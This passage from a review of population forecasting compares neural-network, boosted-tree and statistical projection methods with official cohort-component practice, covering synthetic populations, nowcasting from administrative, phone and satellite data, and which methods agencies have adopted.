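The projection for China is 1.186 billion people in 2050, with a standard deviation of 27 million. Qi gives the UN's range as 1.21 to 1.26 billion. He criticizes the UN for relying on high and low variants, but the UN has also published probabilistic projections since 2014.

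Qi's checks show that the model can reproduce the past, which is easier than forecasting. The model matches the age groups in China's 2000, 2010 and 2020 censuses, but Qi used those censuses to fit it. It also matches past fertility rates that he did not give it. This is a somewhat better check, but fertility rates follow closely from the numbers of babies and women, and he gave it data on both.

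The projections depend on assumptions that do not come from the neural networks. Qi projects the rates as a random walk from their recent levels and leaves out migration. For South Korea, this gives a population of 25 million in 2070, with a standard deviation of 1 million. Statistics Korea's low variant is 30.1 million in 2072. Qi's projection may turn out to be closer, but its range seems too narrow, because nobody knows whether South Korean fertility will recover.

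### Synthetic populations

Transport planners often need to know more than people's age and sex. They use synthetic populations, which are lists of artificial individuals whose ages, jobs, households and cars match those of the real population as closely as possible. A new metro line can take 20 years to build, so planners also need to project these lists into the future.

In *The Fragility of Synthetic Populations over Time*, Darsel, Côme and colleagues (2026) took a 1% sample of the 2013 census for Île-de-France, the region around Paris, and described each person by eight characteristics. They compared the sample, and synthetic populations generated from it, with the census for every year to 2021.

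Reusing the 2013 sample made the average error for single characteristics ten times larger by 2021, and tripled it for combinations of three characteristics, such as age, job and number of cars. A population from a diffusion model, the kind of neural network that also generates images, became only 15% to 19% less accurate, because it was much less accurate to begin with.

Darsel and colleagues tried four ways of updating the population, all with correct figures for the later years:

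- Reweighting the 2013 individuals to match later totals for all eight characteristics worked best, but nobody has such totals in advance.
- Reweighting them to match only age, sex and district, which France's statistical office does project, helped much less. When the starting point was the real sample, it barely helped at all.
- Adding and removing individuals to match the combined distribution of age, sex and district gave nearly the same result.
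- Aging each person year by year, with changes in jobs, marriages and households, made the combinations of characteristics less accurate than leaving the 2013 population unchanged.

The last method resembles a cohort-component projection for individuals, but its failure is not evidence against the cohort-component method. Darsel and colleagues had no data that followed the same people over time, so they let most characteristics change independently of one another, apart from their link to age. They also left out migration to and from other regions. Their results still show that a good projection by age and sex is not enough to keep a detailed synthetic population up to date.

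### Estimating the present sooner

Better data on the current population may improve projections more than better forecasting methods would, especially for migration. Agencies already use administrative records for this. The ONS uses visa records to estimate how many recent immigrants will leave, and the Census Bureau used monthly data on arrivals when it lowered its short-term migration projection in January 2026. These records show a change in migration months or years before a census does, but they are less complete for emigrants, who often leave without notifying the authorities.

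Mobile phone data can show people's movements almost immediately. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic forecast modelling using SSA-XGBoost for smart population management*, combined phone signals with census data for Hebei, a province in northern China. They used boosted trees to predict deaths and migration by age and sex one year ahead. The model explained 99.8% of the variation in the data, but death rates differ so much between young and old that a model that simply repeated last year's rates could also score very highly. Phone data also miss people without phones and count some people twice, and those shares can change from year to year.

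Other researchers use satellite images and similar data to estimate how many people live in each neighborhood between censuses. *Geospatial foundation-model embeddings improve population estimation unevenly across space and scale* (2026) tested summaries of places produced by large pretrained models and found that they improved estimates more in some places and at some scales than in others. The UK Statistics Authority's *Geospatial machine learning for intercensal small area population estimates* (2026) assesses machine learning for English and Welsh neighborhoods against the current official method, which updates the census using changes in administrative records. These methods estimate the present population, so their accuracy is not direct evidence about forecasts 20 years ahead. They could still reduce errors in the base population, which account for much of the error in local projections.

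### Arguments for and against wider use

Machine learning can help most where there are many short series. One area with 15 years of data is not enough to fit a complicated model, but 2,000 such areas provide 30,000 figures. These figures are far from independent, however, because a change in national immigration affects thousands of areas at once. A model trained on all the areas is still based on only one national history. In the test by Wilson and colleagues, every competition method except the neural-network hybrid forecast too few people in total, in both countries and from every starting year.

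Models for national projections have even less data to learn from. About 50 countries have good long-run mortality data, and their death rates have mostly fallen together. Few countries have had very low fertility for long enough to show what happens next, so the UN's Bayesian fertility model relies heavily on data from other countries.

Sudden policy changes are also a problem. A model trained on British migration data from before 2004 could not have predicted the increase that followed the European Union's enlargement. Its forecasts could have reflected the new arrivals sooner than a ten-year average did, but the end of the increase would have been just as difficult to predict.

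Statistical models have the advantage of producing prediction intervals, which most national agencies still do not publish. These intervals need checking, because in the tests Clark's original intervals for life expectancy and the Poisson intervals for deaths were too narrow. If a 95% interval contains only 87% of outcomes, outcomes fall outside it more than twice as often as expected.

In official figures, the parts also have to add up to the total. Wilson and colleagues scaled their local forecasts to match the national projection, which made them more accurate when that projection was accurate but often less accurate when it was not. A similar problem arises in forecasting deaths by cause. In tests on the United States and France, *A Dirichlet-Multinomial-Poisson framework for the coherent analysis and forecast of cause-specific mortality* (2026) found that a method could forecast individual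 causes well and still forecast total deaths poorly.

Finally, an agency has to explain its assumptions to the public. Anyone can understand and dispute the ONS's assumption of 230,000 net migrants a year, but a neural network's weights are harder to understand or dispute. Kim and Kim use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. These can show that a forecast depends heavily on, say, the number of young women in a district, but not whether that relationship will last. Models like Qi's are easier to explain because they still produce ordinary birth and death rates.

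### What agencies have adopted

Official agencies have adopted statistical models mainly for mortality, though the UN also uses them for fertility and migration. The UN uses a version of the Lee-Carter model to work out death rates by age for countries with good records. The ONS fits a statistical model to estimate how fast death rates are falling. The Census Bureau used Lee-Carter as a benchmark for the projections it published in 2000, but its 2023 series uses model life tables. Two expert panels advised the US Social Security system to use Lee-Carter or something consistent with it. *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* (2008), from the system's research office, tested the method on 16 countries.

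None of these agencies uses neural networks or boosted trees for its main national projections, and the evidence so far gives them little reason to. In the fairest tests, machine learning has been slightly better than simple methods in some places and periods and worse in others. Nobody has yet shown that it forecasts a national population by age more accurately than the cohort-component method.
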